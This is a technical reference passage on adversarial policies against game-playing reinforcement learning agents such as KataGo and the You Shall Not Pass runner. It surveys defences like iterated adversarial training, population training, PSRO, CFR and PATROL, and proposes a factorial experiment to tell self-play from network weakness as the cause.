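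After training on the extra positions, KataGo could usually beat the original adversary. That adversary had won every game against KataGo without search, but FAR AI reports that a KataGo network from May 2023, also playing without search, beat it in 94.1% of 2,000 games.

Ring attacks in general still worked. Tseng and colleagues trained the adversary further, and it won 65% of games against a December 2023 network that used 4,096 visits per move. They also found a new attack unrelated to rings, which they call the gift attack. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, apparently because it predicts that it can take one back. But the superko rule forbids the recapture, which would repeat an earlier board position, and a group of the adversary's stones that had looked dead survives. KataGo's network receives an input that marks the moves superko forbids, and the exchange would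 not have helped KataGo even without the rule.

The defence had not created this weakness. When Wu checked older KataGo networks, they misjudged the same positions.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the gift adversary's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to 0%, with no wins in 200 games, and the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring adversary, which built larger, elongated rings. It won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits, far more search than KataGo needs to beat any human. They started from an adversary that could already carry out a ring attack, and the extra training took 293 V100-days, about 0.7% of the compute used to train the May 2024 network.

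### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu mainly wanted a strong Go program, so rings made up only a small part of the training. Tseng and colleagues prioritized robustness. They started with the original KataGo network and its adversary and trained the two in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo.

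KataGo soon won over 95% of games against each new adversary at 256 visits, and kept beating the earlier ones. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to its training data, which still included games from every previous round. But it rarely won 100% of games, even against opponents whose general play was very weak.

The last adversary still won 42% of games against the final KataGo network at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also trained a new adversary, starting from an early version of the original one that had not yet learned to attack rings. It learned its own ring attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the compute used to train its victim. *Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes how this adversary gets KataGo to build rings out of "bamboo joints", a common and normally strong way of connecting stones.

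| KataGo network | Visits per move | New adversary | Adversary's training compute, as a share of KataGo's | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 512 | Gift attack | 6% | 91% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | Ring attack | 13% | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | Same ring attack | 13% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 4,096 | Larger rings | 9% | 75% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | Larger rings | 9% | 56% |
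| After nine rounds | 65,536 | Last of the nine | 26% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | 512 | Fresh adversary | 5% | 81% |
| After nine rounds | 4,096 | Fresh adversary | 5% | 4% |

The compute figures include the training of any earlier adversary that the new one started from.

The defences helped when KataGo searched deeply. The fresh adversary won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, whereas the original adversary had won 97% against the undefended program. With less search, the nine rounds helped little. The fresh adversary won over 60% of games at 256 visits after about 500 V100-days of training, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended network. The defence also made the network somewhat weaker in ordinary play, and it lost 66% of games against the undefended network when both used 4,096 visits.

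Over the nine rounds, training adversaries to find new attacks took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist the attacks already found. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust, if researchers could generate attacks with less compute.

These failures are weak evidence that the network causes the vulnerability, because KataGo still played most of its games against itself and its other opponents varied little. Each of the nine adversaries continued training from the previous one, and all nine attacked rings.

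But the failures also weaken the idea that KataGo trained on too few rings, because nearly a fifth of the games in the nine-round experiment were against an opponent trying to build one. KataGo learned to handle those rings but then misjudged others that differed in ways people find subtle, mainly in size, location or the stones inside them. If it had learned why the first rings were in danger, it should have handled the later ones too.

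### Longer training for the runner

In You Shall Not Pass, Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner only once before attacking it again. An intern at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI ran many more rounds of training with the same network architecture. The runner and its adversary took turns training, and each turn was longer than the last so that each player had time to find a good response to the other.

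With one runner and one adversary, the results swung back and forth. Whichever player was training improved, and the other then caught up. The results became stable once the runner played half of its games against a fixed normal blocker. This does not show that the runner was robust, because the two players may have reached another local equilibrium.

A more complex version used five adversaries as well as the normal blocker, and added an entropy bonus to encourage exploration. The runner generally lost, and sometimes it did not improve even during training. The intern suggested that one small network had too little capacity to handle six opponents whose networks were each as large as its own. Capacity may not be the whole reason, because the adversaries from these runs were also weak and could not beat runners from the simpler version. Changing the network's size did not help, and two layers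 of 64 units worked best.

The adversaries learned several new tricks, including doing the splits and knocking the runner down with a hand. When the intern played the policies against each other, some formed weak cycles of victories. In at least one pairing in a cycle, the winner won only about 54% of games. Longer turns did not reliably make runners more robust.

In *PATROL*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023) found the same instability in a wider set of games. They alternated between attacking and retraining for ten rounds in You Shall Not Pass, simulated Pong, the strategy game StarCraft II and a simple mathematical game, and training did not stabilize in any of the four.

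They explain why with matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. The victim and the adversary keep switching which side they show to beat each other, like the learner that cycled through rock, paper and scissors. In Go, by contrast, KataGo avoided such a cycle by keeping its old games.

*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested several attackers at once. It reports that retrained victims again failed when the attackers were also retrained and the number of attackers changed.

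### Practising against a population

These experiments used few opponents, and most of them were closely related. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) tested whether more opponents would help. They trained one main player against n opponents, which had the same architecture and differed only in their random starting weights. The opponents, in turn, trained against the main player. They used PPO to train every player, including those in the self-play comparison, so the experiment mainly changed the number of opponents.

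One game was Laser Tag, in which two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. Czempin and Gleave trained each victim for 25 million timesteps. Adversaries needed fewer than 15 million timesteps on average to beat a victim trained by self-play, and almost twice as many to beat one trained against 80 opponents.

Training with 80 opponents takes 81 times as much compute as training the main player alone, yet it less than doubled the attacker's work. Adversaries that trained for long enough still beat victims trained this way on average. Self-play victims did better against the longest attacks, though perhaps only because the adversaries' training became unstable. Some self-play victims were hard to beat from the start.

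The results were better in Simple Push, where one player knows which of two landmarks is the target and the other, here the victim, has to work it out by watching. When the victim had practised against just two opponents, an adversary needed at least as much training as the victim to beat it. Practising against 16 opponents gave no clear further benefit. Czempin and Gleave suggest that Simple Push has only a few broad strategies, whereas Laser Tag allows more variety.

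Simple Push also gave a cleaner test of input size than the comparison between ants and humanoids, because the body, physics and goal stayed the same. The attack failed in the original game. Czempin and Gleave then let the players send each other messages that had no effect on the game or the score. A perfect player would ignore these messages, but adversaries succeeded when there were 50 or more possible messages and failed when there were fewer than 25. Training with two opponents removed most of the vulnerability that the extra inputs had caused, so it was avoidable even with those inputs.

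### Training that aims for an equilibrium

A random group of opponents may not include the one that can exploit the network. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) searches for that opponent systematically by training each new player against the equilibrium mixture of the players already in its pool.

In rock-paper-scissors, PSRO adds paper to a pool that contains only rock. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium of this two-player pool is to play paper every time, and PSRO adds scissors next. With all three in the pool, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No new player can beat that mix on average, so PSRO stops instead of cycling.

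In a larger game, each new player requires a full training run, which may not find the best response. This may be why the PSRO players that Rudolph and colleagues tested were often almost completely exploitable. *FightLadder* (2024) applied PSRO and four other multi-agent methods to the fighting game Street Fighter, all using PPO as the update rule. *Reinforcement Learning*, which reports results from the same benchmark, says most of these methods produced players that were less exploitable than one trained only against the game's built-in opponent. But a new PPO opponent still learned to beat every player more than half the time, and it beat the PSRO players between about 88% and 97% of the time.

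Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) has worked best in poker. For each situation, it tracks each action's total regret, which is how much more the player would have won by always choosing that action. The player then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. If the totals are 6 for calling, 2 for raising and −3 for folding, the player calls 75% of the time and raises 25%. The method is called "counterfactual" because it weights each situation by how likely the cards and the opponent would be to lead there if the player tried to reach it. In two-player zero-sum games, the player's average strategy approaches an equilibrium.

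The original method stores these numbers in a table. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) describes Deep CFR, a version that uses one neural network to predict the regrets and another to learn the average strategy. Its test game was flop hold'em, a shortened form of poker with over a billion distinct situations. The network had only 98,948 weights. A perfect opponent could win 0.037 big blinds a hand from Deep CFR, compared with 0.047 from the same architecture trained by neural fictitious self-play.

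So different training made the same network about a fifth less exploitable. Other training choices had a larger effect. When Deep CFR kept adjusting one regret network instead of training a new one each round, exploitability was about 50% higher. When its memory kept only recent data rather than a fair sample from all rounds, exploitability began to rise once the memory was full. The network also matters, since larger ones were less exploitable, up to a point.

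The theory behind Deep CFR connects training and the network directly. After enough rounds, the player's average regret is at most

4 × N × √(A × Δ × e),

where N is the number of situations, A the largest number of actions in any of them, Δ the range of payoffs, and e the network's avoidable prediction error. With no such error, exploitability would fall to zero. With a billion situations, though, the limit is far too loose to guarantee anything about a real network.

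*DeepStack* (2017) combines networks with CFR-based search during play. The paper tested DeepStack and Slumbot, a strong player that uses tables instead of networks, against an attacker that knows its victim's strategy but looks only a short way ahead when choosing its bets. In four versions of the test, the attacker won between 0.5 and 4.0 big blinds a hand from Slumbot but lost between 0.4 and 0.8 to DeepStack. Folding every hand typically loses 0.75. A player that relies on neural networks can therefore resist an attack that defeats a strong player without them. DeepStack may still lose to a stronger attacker, and its search probably accounts for some of its success.

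Training a network with CFR does not always make it hard to exploit. In Reddi and colleagues' experiments, Deep CFR nearly reached an equilibrium in Kuhn poker, a tiny game with three cards, but struggled in the slightly larger Leduc poker. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) reports that in flop hold'em, two newer versions won over 11 chips a hand on average against five rule-based opponents, while an earlier neural version lost about 8. None of those opponents had been trained to beat them, so these results do not measure exploitability.

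The same limitation applies to DeepNash, the program described in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022). DeepNash learns by self-play with R-NaD, one of the methods that Rudolph and colleagues compared, and updates the reference policy each time play stabilizes. DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against each of eight existing Stratego programs. These wins don't show that it can withstand adversarial policies, because KataGo also beat ordinary opponents easily but lost to adversarial ones.

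*NashDreamer* (2026) tested related methods in smaller games by training ten PPO attackers against each player. In a 5 × 5 version of Battleship, the average exploitability of players trained with magnetic mirror descent fell from 1.20 to 0.83 over three checkpoints. An equilibrium would score zero, so these players were still far from one. At the middle checkpoint, players trained with a variant of DeepNash's method were about as exploitable. The true exploitability may be higher than these figures.

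### A defence with a proof

Guo and colleagues went further and offered a proof of robustness for their method, PATROL. PATROL trains a small pool of policies for each side of a game. In every round, it finds the opponent in the pool that does best against a policy and uses PPO to improve the policy against that opponent. At the end, it keeps the strongest policy for each side.

The theorem states that this process approaches a Nash equilibrium, to within the error in the method's estimates of future reward. The result depends on several assumptions:

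- The game has two players, is zero-sum, and has both players act at the same time. This excludes Go and poker.
- The expected result changes smoothly as the policies change.
- Each learning step stays within certain limits.
- The method has enough games, and a large enough network, to estimate future rewards accurately.
- The pool is large enough for its strongest opponent to be a true best response.

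The last assumption leaves out most of the difficulty, because self-play fails at finding a best response. In the experiments, each pool held two policies. The proof also seems to have a gap. It derives an inequality for two successive policies and then applies it to the distance between the current policy and the equilibrium. That step normally requires a simply shaped reward function, which Guo and colleagues say they do not need. Even if the proof were correct, it would not guarantee a good win rate. In You Shall Not Pass, one of the two PATROL players won only 24% of games against the other.

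The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. Guo and colleagues compared PATROL with self-play on the four original robot games, Pong and StarCraft II, using the same architectures for both. For You Shall Not Pass, they used a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, as small as the networks in the first attacks. They then trained new adversaries against the trained players, using PPO and a stronger attack that tries to change the victim's actions as much as possible.

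Against players trained by standard self-play, new PPO adversaries won more often than the victims' own training opponents did. Against players trained with PATROL, neither attack did better than the training opponent in any of the games. The adversaries also stopped behaving strangely, which suggests that lying down or flailing no longer worked. The difference between PATROL and self-play was small in Sumo Ants, where adversaries had always done poorly. PATROL training took about 1.8 times as long as self-play.

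Guo and colleagues also tested self-play with A3C instead of PPO, and adversaries still found stronger responses than the training opponents had. Changing the opponents while keeping PPO had helped in the same games. The A3C players were weaker in ordinary play, which makes their result less reliable, but the comparison is still direct evidence against PPO being the main cause.

### Self-play or the network?

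The best evidence for the self-play explanation comes from PATROL and Simple Push. In both cases, researchers kept the architecture and PPO but changed the training opponents, which made new attacks much less successful. The weakness in those players was therefore not inherent in their networks, at least against the attacks the researchers tried. A longer or more inventive attack might still succeed, as longer attacks did in Laser Tag.

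Tseng and colleagues also suspect self-play in Go and suggest PSRO or DeepNash's method as remedies, but the evidence in Go supports this view less well. If a lack of varied opponents were the only problem, nine rounds of training against ring attacks should have made the next ring attack much harder to find, but at 256 visits they did not. The network learned each kind of ring without learning a rule that covered them all.

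Overall, the evidence points more to self-play than to an inherent weakness in neural networks, but it does not rule out the network as a contributing cause. A learner that generalised better would need to train against fewer opponents to become robust. Two opponents were nearly enough in Simple Push, but 80 were too few in Laser Tag. Czempin and Gleave think the number needed may depend more on how many broad strategies a game allows than on how many situations it contains. If so, a practical number of opponents might make even a Go program robust. If the number instead grows with the number of situations, there may be no practical replacement for self-play, even if it is the immediate cause of the weakness.

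## An experiment that would separate the explanations

Most experiments so far have changed one thing at a time. PATROL changed the training opponents while keeping PPO, and separately replaced PPO with A3C while keeping self-play. Such comparisons can't show whether two causes work together. For example, PPO might produce fragile players only when they practise against copies of themselves.

To find out, researchers would have to train victims with every combination of the options, in a factorial design. Mohan and colleagues did something similar for observation attacks, with 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence, but they mainly varied how agents were tested. The design below varies how agents are trained, and is this reference's own proposal, not a published study.

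### Three choices with three options each

| Choice | First option | Second option | Third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update rule | PPO | A3C | SAC |
| Policy class | Multilayer perceptron | Transformer | No neural network |
| Training opponents | Latest copy | Random past copies | Growing pool of opponents trained to beat the learner |

These options make 27 combinations. PPO and A3C both learn from recent games, but A3C does not use clipping or go through each batch several times. SAC reuses stored games. DQN would be a poor choice for games with hidden information because it cannot randomise.

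The pool follows a suggestion by Gleave and colleagues to keep adding new opponents and train against each one for a long time to avoid local equilibria. All victims should use the same code for details like input scaling, and each update rule should get the same amount of tuning, especially of its entropy bonus.

The first stage would use a small board game with hidden pieces, such as hidden tic-tac-toe, because the software from Rudolph and colleagues can compute an exact best response there. This gives a victim's true exploitability, which doesn't depend on how well an attacker was trained. Even smaller games, like Leduc poker, would be less useful because, as Rudolph and colleagues point out, a player does well in them by learning precise choices for a few recurring situations. In a larger game, a player must also play well in a vast number of situations it has never visited, which is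 where neural networks are supposed to fail.

In hidden tic-tac-toe, the policy without a neural network could be a table. Each of the nine squares is either the player's own, known to be the opponent's, or unknown, so the table needs to store at most 3⁹ = 19,683 boards. For each board, it holds one adjustable number per move, which all three update rules can train. A table does not generalise, so comparing it with the networks tests whether generalisation causes the vulnerability. The networks should receive the same nine squares and no record of earlier moves. Every player then loses any information that the order of moves would have given, but no policy class gains an advantage.

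The function that predicts future rewards should then be a table too, or a neural network would still be guiding the training.

The second stage would return to You Shall Not Pass, where the weakness is known to occur. A table would not work there because a humanoid can take too many postures. The simplest alternative is a linear rule, but it may never learn to run past a blocker. If so, this stage would have to omit the nine combinations that use it, and only the board game could compare networks with policies that aren't networks.

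### Matching victims for ordinary skill

The victims must be about equally good against normal opponents. Otherwise a weak player, like the PPO lander, might seem robust only because an attack can't make its results much worse.

The researchers could save a copy of each victim at regular intervals and test every copy against a fixed group of opponents that take no part in training. For each victim, they would pick the copy closest to a target score, such as the original runner's 53% against a normal blocker in You Shall Not Pass. The opponents should have several styles of play, because a single opponent might happen to beat one kind of victim.

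Matching skill in this way does not make victims equally exploitable. Timbers and colleagues trained a Leduc poker player with A2C, a close relative of A3C. It lost 0.72 points a game on average to a strong player trained by regret minimisation, but a perfect best response would win about 2.4 points a game from it, slightly more than from a player that acts at random.

But matching victims by skill can also introduce bias. If PPO reaches the target after 2 million timesteps and the table takes 9 million, the table has had more training. The researchers should therefore compare victims at several skill levels. A difference that appears at only one level may come from the length of training.

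### What each explanation predicts

| Main cause | Expected pattern of exploitability at equal skill |
|---|---|
| Neural networks in general | High for both networks with every update rule and every kind of opponent, low for the table |
| One architecture | High for the perceptron but not the transformer, or the reverse |
| PPO | Higher with PPO than with A3C or SAC, even for the table |
| Learning only from recent games | High with PPO and A3C, lower with SAC |
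| Self-play | Higher against copies than against the pool, even for the table |
| PPO, but only under self-play | Higher with PPO when victims train against copies, no difference when they train against the pool |
| Networks that generalise badly from narrow experience | High for networks trained against copies, low for networks trained against the pool and for all tables |
| Too little training for any learner | Similar in all 27 combinations, and lower after longer training |

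The sixth and seventh rows describe interactions, in which the effect of one choice depends on another. In an invented example, PPO victims have an exploitability of 0.40 after training against copies and 0.10 after training against the pool, while SAC victims have 0.15 and 0.10. Switching from copies to the pool lowers exploitability by 0.30 for PPO but only 0.05 for SAC, so the interaction is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25.

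A developer who trained against the pool could use either algorithm. Averaging over both kinds of opponent would hide this, because PPO's exploitability would be 0.25 and SAC's 0.125, which makes PPO look twice as exploitable in general.

### How a weak attack makes a victim look robust

Nobody can compute a best response in the robot game, so the researchers would have to train adversaries. An adversary's win rate depends on how weak the victim is and how much of that weakness the attack exploits. If an attack happens to suit one kind of victim, that kind will look more fragile than the others.

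Timbers and colleagues measured this effect in a simplified version of two-player Texas hold'em, against simple players whose exploitability they could calculate exactly. They compared their learned attack with local best response, a quick method used in poker.

| Victim | Perfect best response | Learned attack | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 (69%) | 2.31 (99%) |
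| Acts at random | 8.80 | 8.71 (99%) | 5.69 (65%) |

The numbers are in big blinds per game, with the share of the perfect result in brackets. Each attack found nearly all of one victim's weakness but only about two thirds of the other's. *OpenHoldem* (2020), a benchmark for poker programs, explains that local best response looks one action ahead and assumes that both players will only check or call after that. The first victim plays exactly this way, so the method suits it well.

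An attack's settings matter as well as its type. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, studied this for observation attacks on simulated robots that act alone. They trained agents with six defences, all based on PPO, and attacked each with 432 versions of one learned attack, differing only in settings. For each defence, they picked out the most damaging 5% of versions, about 22. The six lists overlapped little, so an attacker who tunes an attack on one agent and reuses it on another may badly overestimate the second agent's robustness.

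They also found large differences between types of attack. A walking robot that had trained against a learned attacker scored 5,781 in normal conditions. Its worst score was 4,701 under one family of attacks (19% lower) and 1,624 under another (72% lower).

Andam and colleagues therefore used 2,328 learned attackers per agent, whereas earlier studies typically used 30 to 200. They also warn against averaging over attacks. Among five of their agents, the one that never failed catastrophically did not rank first by mean or median score. They recommend reporting the worst result, or the average of the worst few percent.

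These results come from attackers that edit the victim's observations, and nobody has shown that the results apply equally to opponents in a shared game. But both kinds of attacker learn by trial and error against a frozen victim, so both can fail because of bad settings. Gleave and colleagues ran 100 random trials to help choose their settings, but none of those trials used You Shall Not Pass.

### Stronger adversaries

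Three later methods found more than the original attack did, and all three work by acting in the game.

In *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021), the adversary learns to predict the victim's next action and estimates how strongly the victim is reacting to it at each moment. It is rewarded for movements that change what the victim does, as well as for winning. Against the original runner, it won about 60% of games on average, compared with just over 50% for the original method, and it reached 50% after 11 million timesteps instead of 20 million. In simulated Pong, it won 100% of games instead of 90%.

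*Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trains an adversary to maximise the difference between its own reward and the victim's. The original adversary maximises only its own reward, which in many games doesn't necessarily lower the victim's, for instance because players also earn points for collecting resources. In StarCraft II, the new adversary won 98% of games, while the original method won 31%.

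When the StarCraft victim was retrained against the original kind of adversary, it avoided defeat in 87% of games against that adversary but in only 4% against the stronger one. A researcher who tested it only against the original kind would have concluded that retraining had worked.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this method offers no advantage in a strictly zero-sum game, where lowering the victim's reward is the same as raising the attacker's. It would therefore be redundant in the board game.

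Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, attacked 20 agents trained with PPO to play simulated football. Adversaries that could observe the activations in the victim's last hidden layer did as well after 5 million timesteps as ordinary adversaries did after 50 million. Showing the adversary only the victim's action probabilities and estimate of future reward gave a smaller but still clear improvement.

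The adversary should see only the victim's action probabilities and value estimates, which every victim in this design has. Letting it see activations would bias the comparison between policy classes. A tabular policy has no hidden layers, so the attack would find more weaknesses in networks simply because it had more information about them.

Each robot victim would therefore face five attacks:

- the original PPO attack
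- the same attack with SAC in place of PPO
- the method that predicts the victim's actions
- the method that maximises the difference in rewards
- an adversary that sees the victim's action probabilities and value estimates

The second attack is included in case PPO-trained attackers are especially good at finding mistakes in PPO-trained victims. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) sets a precedent by using both PPO and SAC to train the attackers that edit observations. A victim's score would be its result against the most successful of the five.

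The researchers should also try these attacks in the board game, leaving out the redundant one. Comparing the results with the exact best response would show what share of the weakness each attack finds in each kind of victim. If the attacks found 95% of the weakness in networks but only 70% in tables, a similar gap between networks and linear rules in the robot game would be weak evidence of a real difference between them.

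### Cost

With five random seeds for each of the 27 combinations, the robot stage has 135 victims. Five attacks on each make 675 runs. In the original study, one attack took about 8 hours on 4 processor cores, or 32 core-hours, so the attacks alone would take 21,600 core-hours. A single 64-core machine could finish them in about two weeks.

Training the victims would take far more compute. The least-trained original victim was trained for 680 million timesteps. At the original attack's speed of 20 million timesteps per 32 core-hours, training each victim for that long would take 1,088 core-hours.

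| Part of the study | Calculation | Core-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on robot victims | 675 × 32 | 21,600 |
| Trying 20 attack settings per combination | 27 × 20 × 32 | 17,280 |
| Training robot victims | 135 × 1,088 | 146,880 |
| Training victims for one board game | 135 × 49 | 6,615 |

The last row uses the average CPU time per run in the experiments by Rudolph and colleagues, who used over 345,000 CPU-hours for 7,000 runs. Computing the 135 exact best responses would add only four and a half hours, at two minutes each.

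The total is about 192,000 core-hours, a little over half of what Rudolph and colleagues used. This estimate is probably too low, because transformers and pools of opponents need extra compute and the victims' training needs tuning. Trying 50 settings for each combination in the board game would add about 66,000 core-hours.

Twenty attack settings per combination is also a compromise. When Andam and colleagues tried up to 56 random settings for one attack, they never beat the best result from a full search of 432, though more settings brought them closer. A search of that size on every robot victim would take almost 1.9 million core-hours (135 × 432 × 32) for a single type of attack.

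### More games or more seeds?

Chance matters little within a pairing of one victim and one adversary. If the adversary wins 86% of 1,000 games, the standard error is

√(0.86 × 0.14 / 1,000) ≈ 0.011,

so the true win rate is probably within about 2 percentage points of 86%.

Differences between training runs are much larger. The three victims in Sumo Humans were trained in the same way from different random seeds, and they lost 88%, 62% and 45% of games to their adversaries. The standard deviation of those figures is about 22 points, and playing more games would not reduce it. This estimate is rough because it comes from only three victims, but it is ten times the uncertainty from playing 1,000 games.

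The adversary's random seed matters too. Gleave and colleagues reported a win rate of 86% against the runner for the best of five adversaries. When Wu and colleagues ran the same method against the same runner with eight random seeds, the average win rate was just over 50%, and they attribute the gap to the seeds. Taking the best of several runs is reasonable when the aim is to find a victim's worst weakness, but the best of 50 runs will usually beat the best of five, so the experiment must use the same number of adversary runs against every victim.

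If win rates vary between victims by about 22 points, the design can detect effects of these sizes with 95% confidence:

| Comparison | Victims in each group | Smallest clear difference |
|---|---|---|
| One combination with another | 5 | 27 points |
| PPO with SAC, averaged over everything else | 45 | 9 points |
| Whether better opponents help PPO more than SAC | 15 | 22 points |

The factorial design measures overall effects efficiently because every victim provides data on all three choices. Interactions are harder to detect. For example, if PPO were harmful only under self-play, and by less than about 22 points, an experiment with five seeds would probably not detect the effect. Using twenty seeds would halve that threshold to about 11 points but require four times as many training runs.

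### Results that would refute an explanation

The claim that no neural network can avoid the weakness would be the easiest to refute. One network with exploitability close to zero in the board game would refute it, at least for games of that size, because exploitability there is computed exactly and a stronger attack could not change the result. A network that withstood all five attacks in the robot game would be weaker evidence, since a sixth might succeed. The weaker claim, that networks are more exploitable than other learners, would be refuted if tables with the same training and skill were just as exploitable.

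PPO would not be the main cause if A3C and SAC victims were as exploitable as PPO victims after training against each of the three kinds of opponent. The difference would have to be small, not just statistically insignificant, because an experiment with five seeds could easily miss a moderate difference. If PPO victims were more exploitable only when they trained against copies of themselves, both sides would be partly right, because PPO would contribute to the weakness but developers could remove it without giving up PPO.

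Self-play is harder to rule out as a cause. If victims trained against the pool were no better than those trained against copies of themselves, self-play might not be the cause, or the pool might have lacked the opponents that mattered. In the board game, the researchers could check by repeatedly computing the exact best response to the victim and adding it to the pool. If a network trained against these opponents for a long time and stayed exploitable, a lack of suitable opponents could no longer explain the weakness.

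Some results would be ambiguous. If all 27 combinations were equally exploitable, the cause could be anything they shared, such as the length of training or a detail of the code. If networks were exploitable and tables were not, bad generalisation would be the natural explanation, but the networks might also have been too small or needed more training. Larger networks and longer training runs could distinguish between these possibilities.

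The explanation might also differ between the two games. Self-play could explain most of the weakness in hidden tic-tac-toe, where a learner can practise on nearly every board, while the network's generalisation could matter more in You Shall Not Pass, which has too many possible situations for that. Since the games differ in both size and type, the researchers would need to test a series of similar games of increasing size to find out whether size caused the difference.
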